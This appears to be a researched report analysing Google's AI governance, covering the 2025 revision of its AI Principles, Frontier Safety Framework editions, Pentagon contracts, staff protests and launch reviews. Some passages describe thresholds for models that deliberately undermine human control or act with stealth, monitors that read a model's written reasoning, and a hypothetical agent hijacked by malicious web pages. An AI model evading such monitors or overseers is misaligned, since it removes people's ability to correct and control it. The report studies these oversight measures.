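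Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that post, *Responsible AI*. It covered the progress report first, then the framework, and finally the Principles. It named the three new headings and linked to the full text, but didn't mention that Google had dropped the prohibitions. Google also added a short notice to the 2018 announcement, directing readers to the new version.

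Journalists noticed the deletion the same day. Bloomberg had screenshots of the missing passage, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). When Bloomberg and AFP asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred both to the post.

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. They pointed to new common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, and wrote that Google had come to understand AI's potential and risks better. They also wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

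The point about general-purpose technology has some merit. A ban based on a product's principal purpose works well for software built for one customer, but badly for a model that drafts emails and could also help plan a raid. This is a reason to write a better rule for general models, but it does not justify leaving Google free to build custom weapons, which the old wording covered fairly easily.

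Common standards replace only part of what Google removed. The NYU Stern centre points out that the EU's AI Act bans some uses of live facial recognition in public places and imposes strict duties on other kinds of surveillance. The Act excludes military applications, so it does not replace the ban on weapons. Only one of the stated reasons, competition between states, relates directly to weapons, and Hassabis and Manyika did not say that Google removed the ban because of it.

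In the post, Google said that when making such decisions in future, it would keep to work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or used widely available technology, which was also a factor in the 2018 text. Google wrote in the post that its work would "stay consistent with" human rights, which is firmer than the wording of the Principles. Many critics quoted the phrase "national security", which appears in the post but not in the Principles.

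AFP also noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the revision, and that Trump had since rescinded an order by Joe Biden that required AI companies to share test results showing serious risks. Google has not linked the revision to either event.

### The effect on frontier safety

A critic could argue that the revision also weakened frontier safety. Google writes that the Frontier Safety Framework enables deployment "consistent with our AI Principles", and those principles no longer contain absolute prohibitions. On this view, the framework now depends on a balancing test.

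The quotation is accurate, and the phrase "consistent with" the Principles is older than the revision. Google DeepMind used it in version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, when the prohibitions were in force, and it has appeared in every edition since. Because Google has revised the Principles, a release no longer has to respect the bans on weapons and unlawful surveillance to be "consistent with" the Principles.

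But the phrase states an aim, and none of the five steps in version 3.1 requires anyone to consult the Principles. Google DeepMind's other descriptions suggest a similarly loose connection. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the Principles a guide for developing the framework, while its frontier safety page presents the two as rules that the company uses "alongside" each other.

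The Principles no longer contain absolute prohibitions, but this matters little to the framework because the old prohibitions mostly didn't limit what Google could do with a dangerous general-purpose model. If Google had trained a model past the CCL for biological weapons in 2024, the weapons ban would probably not have applied, because the principal purpose of such a model is to answer questions and write software. The item on overall harm would have applied, but it allowed Google to proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the 2025 text leads to the same test.

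The conclusion is therefore partly right about the framework but wrong about the cause. Google does balance safety against innovation in version 3.1, but it already did so in version 1.0, almost nine months before the revision, when Google DeepMind called it "crucial" to strike a balance between reducing risks and "fostering access and innovation". Balancing is also only part of the framework, because a model past a misuse CCL needs a safety case and review before external release, whatever its benefits.

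Defenders of Google can correctly add that the CCL thresholds never depended on the list of banned applications. Google already defined them by capability while the list existed, and removing the list did not raise or lower any of them.

They can also point out that Google strengthened the framework on the same day. Version 1.0 had described several levels of security for model weights but had not matched them to CCLs. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended a level for each CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The weapons and cyber thresholds were given level 2, and those for models that could accelerate or automate AI research were given levels 3 and 4.

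Version 2.0 also required a safety case for every model at a misuse CCL. Previously, safety cases had been part of one of several illustrative levels of protection. Google added two thresholds for models that might deliberately undermine human control. At the lower threshold, an automated monitor would check the model's written reasoning for signs of such behaviour. Monitoring would no longer be enough at the higher threshold. Google had no mitigation ready for it and listed developing one as future work.

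Google loosened other commitments in the same edition:

- **Pausing.** In version 1.0, if a model reached the warning level before suitable mitigations were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols to keep the model from passing a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold.
- **A target for safeguards.** The version 1.0 description of a safety case included a target that safeguards had to meet before release, with the aim of keeping incidents below a number fixed in advance. Google dropped the target in version 2.0.
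- **Other companies.** Google wrote in version 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 1.0 had no such condition.

Version 3.1 no longer contains the condition about other companies. The promise to pause was also weakened further, and version 3.1 has no clause about putting development on hold, although the review can still block an external release. The same-day edition offers the defence only limited support because it added real duties but made some existing ones easier to satisfy. Neither document connects the loosening with the new Principles, and the shared date is weak evidence of a shared cause.

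The critic's argument still holds for customers whom Google has approved. In the framework, Google defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. An allied air force that uses a version of Gemini to choose targets, under a contract with Google, is not a threat actor in any ordinary sense. The weapons ban would have stopped Google from building that version. The framework was never designed to prevent this, and under the new Principles Google decides by weighing benefits and risks. The revision therefore removed a limit on powerful models that the framework does not replace.

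The old bans also did not depend on measuring a model's capabilities. If Google's testers underestimate a model, the framework's safeguards may never take effect because the model appears to be below the threshold. A ban on targeting software applies regardless of the model's scores. The bans were therefore a useful backup, though only for products whose purpose was clear.

There may also be an indirect effect, because reviewers who must decide what counts as "acceptable" risk could look to the company's values for help. A reviewer who reads in the Principles that AI systems should be "appropriately cautious" might set a stricter standard than one who reads about "rapid iteration". This is plausible, but Google publishes too little about its reviewers' reasoning for outsiders to tell whether it happens.

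### Objections and Google's answer

The day after the revision, the US privacy organisation EPIC published *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), which accuses Google of replacing its commitments with imprecise ones just as the government was removing its own safeguards. EPIC wants Google to honour its earlier commitments. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) calls the change a "dangerous precedent".

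Human Rights Watch argues that Google's ability to suddenly drop its own prohibitions shows why voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law. It concedes that nobody outside the company knows how closely Google followed the old Principles, but notes that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. This may be the most practical loss, because an employee who could once say that a project broke a company rule must now argue that Google has misjudged its benefits and risks, usually with less information than the managers who approved it.

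Employees objected to both the decision and how Google made it. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), union president Parul Koul, a Google software engineer, complained that the company had acted without input from its staff or the public, even though employees had long felt it should stay out of "the business of war". The activist group No Tech for Apartheid saw defence contracts as the only plausible motive and feared that Google would begin to build custom AI for armed forces. The dispute returned in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called its terms "shameful", according to Fortune (2026).

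*Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, defends Google, arguing that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that refusing to take part "doesn't make the risks go away". It also notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had dropped their own restrictions on military work in 2024, which weakens the charge that Google set a precedent. The competitors' earlier moves are less persuasive as a justification, because a company's promise to refuse certain work matters most when its rivals are willing to do it.

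The most detailed challenge came from three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch. In a letter to Pichai dated 19 February 2025, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they complained that Google had announced the new Principles without mentioning what it had removed. They asked for written answers to seven questions by 7 March.

The senators asked whether Google was developing or had deployed anything that could count as a weapon, as surveillance in violation of international norms, or as a technology likely to cause overall harm. They asked why Google had removed the limits and how exactly it would carry out the new clauses on oversight and testing. They also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before doing any work that conflicted with the 2018 Principles.

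Google does not appear to have published a reply. Its public answer remains the post by Hassabis and Manyika, which covers some of what the senators asked. Hassabis and Manyika give general reasons for revising the Principles and describe a case-by-case test for new work. They do not say whether Google was building weapons or surveillance systems, and they do not promise that the company will consult anyone before it does.

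## Military and government use since the revision

Five months after Google dropped its ban on weapons work, it announced a contract to develop AI for the US Defense Department. In April 2026 it agreed to let the department use Gemini on classified networks, where the armed forces plan missions and choose targets. The Frontier Safety Framework places few limits on this work, because Google wrote the misuse rules to guard against attackers, and they do not discuss governments that buy a model.

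### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

In 2018, roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's drone-footage work for the Pentagon, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google then gave up the project.

Google has kept Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, despite similar objections. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the project supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Google held this contract while its ban on weapons was in force, but selling a general cloud service to an army did not clearly break the rule, because such a service has no single principal purpose.

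### The agreements with the Pentagon

On 14 July 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced an agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The award notice, reprinted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), describes prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The $200 million is a ceiling, and the government committed only $1,999,998 at signing.

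Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed equivalent contracts that month. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence.

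On 27 April 2026, the Pentagon said it was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to its AI portal, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). The next day, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed the deal to CNBC.

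The classified deal extends Google's existing Pentagon contract. The Next Web reported that under the deal, Google provides its models through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model, and does not build custom models or military applications. In May, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, listed Google as one of eight companies whose AI it would put on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

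In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified contract. Outsiders therefore know its terms mainly from press reports and do not know which military units use Gemini or what they use it for.

### Limits on weapons and surveillance

According to The Next Web, the contract says that Google does not intend its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including their choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that nobody should use it that way. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

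Google also gave up any right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

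The surveillance language is both weak and narrow. It covers only domestic surveillance, whereas Google's 2018 ban referred to international norms and so could protect people in other countries. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, which would allow the Pentagon to conduct mass surveillance at home if enough people supervised it. The requirement that uses be lawful adds limited protection because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, according to Nolan's legal experts.

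OpenAI seems to have obtained better terms. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, and Bullock thought its contract guaranteed that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that the company had published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Biddle found an entirely redacted section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's papers and no such section in Google's. That comparison is uneven because the government has released OpenAI's classified-network contract but not Google's.

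### Threat actors and authorised users

The framework defines misuse to cover only the acts of "threat actors", a term Google DeepMind does not define. In computer security, it usually means criminals, terrorists or hostile states. A defence ministry that uses Gemini under contract is an authorised user, and if it uses the model to plan an air strike, it is doing something Google agreed to support.

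The misuse thresholds are also poorly suited to a military or government customer. The CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors", which excludes a major military. The cyber CCL does not specify who the attacker is, so a model that greatly helped a government's hackers could reach it. Google would respond by adding safeguards against threat actors, but it could exempt the government from those safeguards. The framework does not include targeting or surveillance as risk domains, so a model could be excellent at both and remain below every CCL.

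Elsewhere in the framework, Google says that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities. Google also aims to share information with government authorities if a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework doesn't discuss what to do when the government is the customer.

The framework still applies to models that Google supplies to the Pentagon, since this is an external deployment. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL, so Google could supply it to the Pentagon, or anyone else, without a safety case.

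With a more capable model, the framework could conflict with the contract. If the model had reached the cyber CCL, Google would need a safety case before supplying it, and that case would probably rely on refusals, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. But Google might be unable to monitor use on a classified network, and the government could ask Google to relax the refusals.

Google's reviewers could take this into account, because the framework lists the chance that someone will have mitigations "deactivated" as a factor in risk assessments. But the framework also treats small, private deployments as less risky than public ones, so the reviewers could decide that vetted military users need fewer safeguards. Google has not said publicly how it would resolve this conflict.

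The framework's rules on misalignment suit military customers better because they don't depend on the user's intentions. A model that evades its overseers is dangerous even when they are soldiers acting lawfully. If a model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment, including to an army.

### A request to select targets

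Suppose a US defence agency wants help ranking 600 possible targets a day, using drone images and intercepted messages. One officer will approve or reject each target during an eight-hour shift.

The 2018 Principles ruled out custom targeting software, but access to an ordinary Gemini model would have been harder to judge. Google could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose was general. But the ban also covered a technology's principal "implementation", and a critic could have replied that this agency was implementing Gemini as part of a weapons system.

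Under the 2025 Principles, Google could supply either the custom software or the ordinary model if it judged the benefits large enough and provided "appropriate" human oversight. Google does not publish these assessments, but one case suggests that its reviewers sometimes reject projects. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

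The framework would not settle the matter, because Google would test Gemini for the dangerous capabilities on the framework's list, which does not include ranking targets.

The usage policy might restrict the request, but outsiders cannot tell how. Google told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts for compliance with its acceptable use policy and AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Google has not explained how it enforces the acceptable use policy on a network it may be unable to monitor.

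The contract is the only layer that mentions target selection, and it would probably allow this use. The agency could argue that the officer provides "appropriate human oversight", although 600 targets in eight hours leaves 48 seconds for each. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for human control of AI weapons, according to Axios. Under that rule, one officer could still approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour shift, at five seconds each.

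If Google thought that 48 seconds was too little, it could object to the operation but not veto it. If Gemini refused to rank some of the targets, the agency could ask Google to change the safety settings. Google might never learn about the problem. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI.

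### Google's case for the work

Much of Google's government work has nothing to do with choosing targets. The company's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it helps with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. For example, Google Public Sector announced a $48 million contract to provide a cloud platform for the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the armed forces' supply chain. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google also expects government employees to use its AI agents for tasks such as drafting papers and analysing documents.

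Google says that providing API access to its commercial models on standard industry terms is a "responsible approach to supporting national security". Its spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

There is also a good argument against giving Google a veto. Elected governments, unlike Google's executives, answer to voters, legislatures and courts for their military decisions. A supplier could also endanger soldiers by withdrawing a tool during an operation. But Google could have accepted this argument and still asked for binding limits in advance, as Anthropic did.

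When Anthropic refused to remove its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Google could reasonably fear similar treatment if it made such a demand. Refusing might also have achieved little, since seven other companies agreed to supply AI for the same classified networks.

A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded to Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried that Google had set a precedent and would find it much harder to get stricter terms once its models were more capable.

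### Staff protests and management's replies

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began organising against a deal two months before Google signed one. Turner (2026) reports in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in late February 2026. Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it before Google signed.

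On 27 April, more than 560 employees published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signatories argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee Google would not become associated with serious harm. News of the Pentagon deal broke hours later. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number on the Maven petition.

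Management did not reverse its decision this time. It told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military, but a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly mention the new agreement. According to Turner, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this cannot be reconciled with the removal of the weapons ban. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

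Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, attributes the weaker protest partly to layoffs and partly to Google's response to the earlier dispute. The company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

Several opponents then resigned. Turner left, and in June *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had also left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. When the BBC asked about the departures, Google pointed to its channels for raising concerns and its rules against retaliation. Liguori said people at the company were afraid to speak.

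Staff in Britain are now seeking more formal power through union recognition. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles such recognition, to allow a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The application covered about 1,000 employees. The company replied that it respected their right to decide and had acted in good faith.

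*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. With that right, an engineer could decline to work on a targeting system, though Google could still assign the work to someone else. The vote had not taken place by 1 December.

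## How Google reviews AI launches

Google reviews its AI models and products internally before it releases them. These reviews can cover any kind of harm, including harms that the Frontier Safety Framework leaves out or that fall below its thresholds. They began in 2018 as a check on whether projects followed the new AI Principles, and Google has reorganised the people who run them several times since.

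### The AI Principles review

In December 2018, six months after publishing the Principles, Google announced a formal process for reviewing new projects, products and deals. A responsible innovation team ran the process day to day and made the initial assessments. 9to5Google reported that the team included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, and that some members were part-time. Google also set up a group of senior experts from a range of fields, but did not publicly name the people in either group. It offered ethics training, based on a project at Santa Clara University, to encourage teams to consider the Principles themselves.

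By then Google had completed about 100 reviews and found most of the projects in line with the Principles, according to WinBuzzer. The reviews led Google to change its research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from their lip movements. Google also decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let customers' software analyse faces, until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. Kent Walker (2018), the company's senior vice president for global affairs, described this as one of a small number of such cases.

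Google postponed the facial recognition service rather than refusing to build it, but the decision shows that a review can address risks a written rule may not cover. The 2018 ban on surveillance covered technology that violated international norms, so it might not have applied to a face-matching service that anyone can rent and that has many lawful uses. Reviewers could still consider what customers were likely to do with it. They could reach the same decision today, because it did not depend on the prohibitions that Google removed in 2025.

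The most recent known refusal is Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition. It is harder to interpret because Google did not publicly attribute the withdrawal to the reported ethics review.

Google also tried to get outside advice. Walker had said in 2018 that a group of external experts would complement the internal reviews. The company announced an advisory council on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

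### Reorganisations from 2021 to 2024

On 18 February 2021, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise the groups working on ethics research and products, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had also changed its research review process after "a prominent researcher left", apparently the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. It wanted the process to be more consistent and transparent.

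The responsible innovation team ran Google's AI Principles reviews. In 2022, Google expanded the team and moved it to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which serves the whole company, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The move probably gave the reviewers some distance from the product teams whose work they judged.

A team building an AI product could get help well before the review. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes office hours with experts and "adversarial proactive fairness" testing, in which testers look for unfair results before users encounter them. Before launch, the team "can request" an AI Principles review, and reviewers then carry out a structured assessment. That wording suggests at least some reviews depended on the team asking for one, which a team that had overlooked a problem would have had less reason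 to do.

The responsible innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, Gemini's predecessor, according to OODA Loop. That is about two per working day. At that pace, a small team would have had little time for most projects, though it could have cleared the simple ones quickly and spent longer on products such as Bard.

In January 2024 Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, suddenly left the role, and Google began to restructure the team. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* cites four people familiar with the changes. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reported that about 10% of the team stayed and 90% moved to trust and safety, and that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, had also left.

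The spokesperson could have been right, because trust and safety staff deal with abuse of products already in use, and ethics reviewers who work beside them may learn more about what goes wrong. But the change left a much smaller central team to apply the same standard across the company. Google has not published enough about individual reviews for outsiders to compare their quality before and after the move.

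The responsible innovation team had been part of Google's global affairs division, and Google DeepMind's responsibility staff were reportedly due to move to the same division two and a half years later.

### Model and product reviews in 2026

Google now reviews models and applications separately, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and approves their release. An application built on a model goes through three kinds of review:

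- "launch infrastructure", presumably the internal software that teams use to register a launch and collect approvals;
- central risk reviews by experts;
- forums that specialise in particular kinds of application.

This division saves work because the reviewers of a homework helper and a coding assistant can rely on one judgement of the model both products use. They can concentrate on each product's users and settings. For example, Google says it takes extra care with users under 18 and expands to new countries in phases so it has time to consider safety in each language and region.

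Google says that the Launch Review forum "approves" model releases, but says only that the other bodies review applications. These reviews are meant to confirm that a launch meets Google's responsibility standards and to identify whether it needs more safeguards. Google does not say which body makes the final decision on a product, or what happens if a central expert objects and a product forum does not.

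The AI Principles still guide the reviews, though Google no longer describes a separate AI Principles review like the one it created in 2018. In describing its review forums, Google also does not say how many launches they reviewed, changed or refused, whereas in 2018 it gave a total and examples.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, including priorities for technical safety, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. It does not approve launches. Its members could raise a worrying pattern of releases with people who can act on it, but Google does not describe the council as a place to appeal individual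 decisions.

### Where frontier assessments enter

The framework's full capability assessment normally comes before a new frontier model's first external release, so the results should be ready when the Launch Review forum considers the model. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) or a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), Google DeepMind allows external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable.

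The Launch Review forum may be that governance function, or a separate safety council may judge the severe risks before the forum decides on the release as a whole. Google has not explained how the two fit together, and its account of Gemini 3 does not make this clear. The company published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) with the launch and later described it as an explanation of why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". "We" could refer to either body or to senior managers.

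Google used to name some of the bodies responsible. Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The table shows what Google wrote in each edition about three decisions.

| Decision | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
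|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan for a model at an alert threshold | Approved by bodies such as the three councils | No approver given | No approver given |
| Safety case before release | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function", which also judges the residual risk |
| Check on how Google follows the framework | AGI Safety Council, periodically | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", after a review at least once a year | Same as version 3.0 |

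The release of a dangerous model depends on approval of its safety case, but Google did not say in version 2.0 which body would give that approval. Google DeepMind (2025) described the approver in the same general terms when it announced that edition. Google named the councils in connection with response plans instead. Critics who say that Google stopped naming the people who approve dangerous releases therefore wrongly assume that version 2.0 named them.

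The change to response plans matters more than the missing names. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve each plan. Google DeepMind dropped that requirement in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1. Google may still require approval internally, but it no longer promises to. The change affects existing models, since Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber tasks.

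### An invented agent built on an approved model

Suppose Google trains a frontier model called Alder. Before release, its testers give Alder a web browser and a tool for running code, then test it on 50 cyber tasks. Alder completes 12, which is below the alert threshold of 20, and it reaches no threshold in any other domain. The framework therefore requires no further decision, and the Launch Review forum considers Alder's other risks and approves the release.

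Six months later, a product team uses Alder, without retraining it, to build an agent that repairs company networks. The team gives the agent a security scanner and access to stored passwords, and lets it work for several days. The agent can also start 100 copies of itself and divide a job among them.

The agent is a new application, so it goes through the product reviews. Google has built a sandbox for testing agents, a simulated online world where they can face realistic attacks without endangering anyone. In February 2026 it was also introducing "buddy agents", automated monitors that record what an agent does and check in real time whether it is following the rules. A team called Novel AI Testing evaluates advanced agents on a large scale.

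The reviewers might ask for the safeguards Google uses for Gemini in Chrome. A second model blocks actions that don't match what the user wants, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. These measures work well against an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked by a malicious web page, but they do little if the user is the attacker. A criminal trying to break into a hospital's network would confirm every step, and the second model would allow each action because it matches what the user wants.

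Google would have to repeat the frontier tests with the new tools to learn how much the agent would help such a criminal. Even if the agent could now complete 31 of the 50 tasks, well above the alert threshold, it is unclear whether anyone would have to run the tests that would show this.

A strict reader would say that there is no new version of Alder to reassess, because its weights have not changed. But Google defines CCLs as levels that "models or systems" can reach, so a more cautious reader could argue that a model with powerful new tools is, for an attacker's purposes, a new version. Google does not say which reading its staff use.

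More training would trigger the lighter check for new versions, but its general benchmarks might miss the danger. If the team fine-tuned Alder on records of network repairs, its general score might rise only from 81 to 82 while it became much better at breaking into networks. Google "may" add some quick cyber tests, which would probably reveal the improvement if the testers used the agent's own tools.

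Google can also run its early warning tests on the agent more often if rapid progress in AI makes the margin below a CCL look too small. Reports of misuse could prompt new tests after launch. Such reports might also require Google to revise its residual risk assessment for a model that had reached a threshold before release, but Alder was below every threshold and may have no such assessment.

A product reviewer might notice the danger and call in the frontier testers. This may be the most likely way for the agent to get a new assessment, since product reviewers know about the new tools. Google mentions "escalation procedures" in version 3.1 but doesn't say whether a product reviewer can use them to demand a frontier test, or whether the launch must wait for the result.

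A result between the alert threshold and the CCL would not stop the launch, but with a result past the CCL, Google would need a safety case and the governance function's approval before launching. Reaching the CCL would also raise a problem with Alder itself, because the model is already public and a customer with skilled engineers could attach tools like the agent's to it. Stopping the agent would make such attacks less convenient, but Google would also have to strengthen Alder's safeguards or restrict access to the model. The framework allows for new safeguards after release but has no rule about when Google must withdraw a model.

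### Who can block a release

Suppose the frontier testers conclude that Alder's agent has reached the cyber CCL. The product team replies that the tests were unrealistic, because real companies have defenders who would notice the attacks. Both positions could be reasonable, and the framework does not specify which person or body decides between them.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI analyst calls for more substance in Google's governance section because Google does not explain there who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. The analyst also objects that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without saying when it would do so or what they would be allowed to see. By comparison, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate section on who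 is responsible for managing risks.

Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure". Version 3.1 describes clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, and legal, compliance and safety reviews. This answers the charge that nobody is responsible, but not the complaint that outsiders can't tell who is. Google had been somewhat more specific in its February progress report, where it named the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It did not name the forum's members or say whether the forum can approve a model over the objections of safety staff.

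Companies reorganise often, so a framework that lists councils by name can soon be out of date, and naming individual reviewers could expose them to outside pressure. Google could avoid both problems by describing roles instead. For example, it could say that a release needs the consent of a senior safety officer who does not report to the head of model development, and that only the chief executive can overrule that officer.

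Independence of this kind matters because of how Google DeepMind is organised. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its new head, oversees both Gemini model development and the Gemini app, as Pichai and Hassabis told employees. The Launch Review forum is part of the same laboratory. Unless its members report to someone elsewhere in Google, the people who build a model and those who approve it all work for him, and he is also responsible for keeping Gemini competitive. He could still block a dangerous release, and would know more about the model than most outsiders, but a reviewer who wanted to delay an important launch might have to challenge their own boss.

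## The Secure AI Framework and the protection of model weights

Google's launch reviews and safeguards work only while Google controls the model, because someone who steals a copy can ignore both. Google's main guidance on preventing such theft is its 2023 Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which describes how organisations can protect AI systems from attack, theft and tampering.

SAIF addresses what attackers could do to an AI system, while the Frontier Safety Framework addresses the severe harm that a model's own capabilities could cause. A bank's fraud detector, for example, is far too limited to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL), but criminals might corrupt its training data so that it ignores their transactions. The bank could use SAIF to guard against that. A frontier model could help a customer plan a cyber attack even if all of Google's servers and passwords were secure.

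The Secure AI Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework overlap on protecting model weights, because the theft of a dangerous model is a security failure that can also lead to severe harm.

### The six elements of SAIF

Google DeepMind describes SAIF as a "defense-in-depth approach", meaning that an attacker who gets past one protection should meet another. The protections cover data, infrastructure, models and applications. SAIF has six elements:

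- strong security foundations, such as control over who can open which files;
- detection and response, so that staff notice an attack and act on it;
- automated defences, which do part of that work at the speed of software;
- harmonised controls across platforms, so that an attacker cannot simply pick the team with the weakest protection;
- adaptable controls, which Google can change as new threats appear;
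- end-to-end risk assessments, which look at the whole system and not only the model.

Google's automated defences include CodeMender, an agent built on Gemini that repairs serious vulnerabilities in code. Google developed it because the company expects that people alone will find it increasingly hard to keep up as AI tools get better at discovering flaws.

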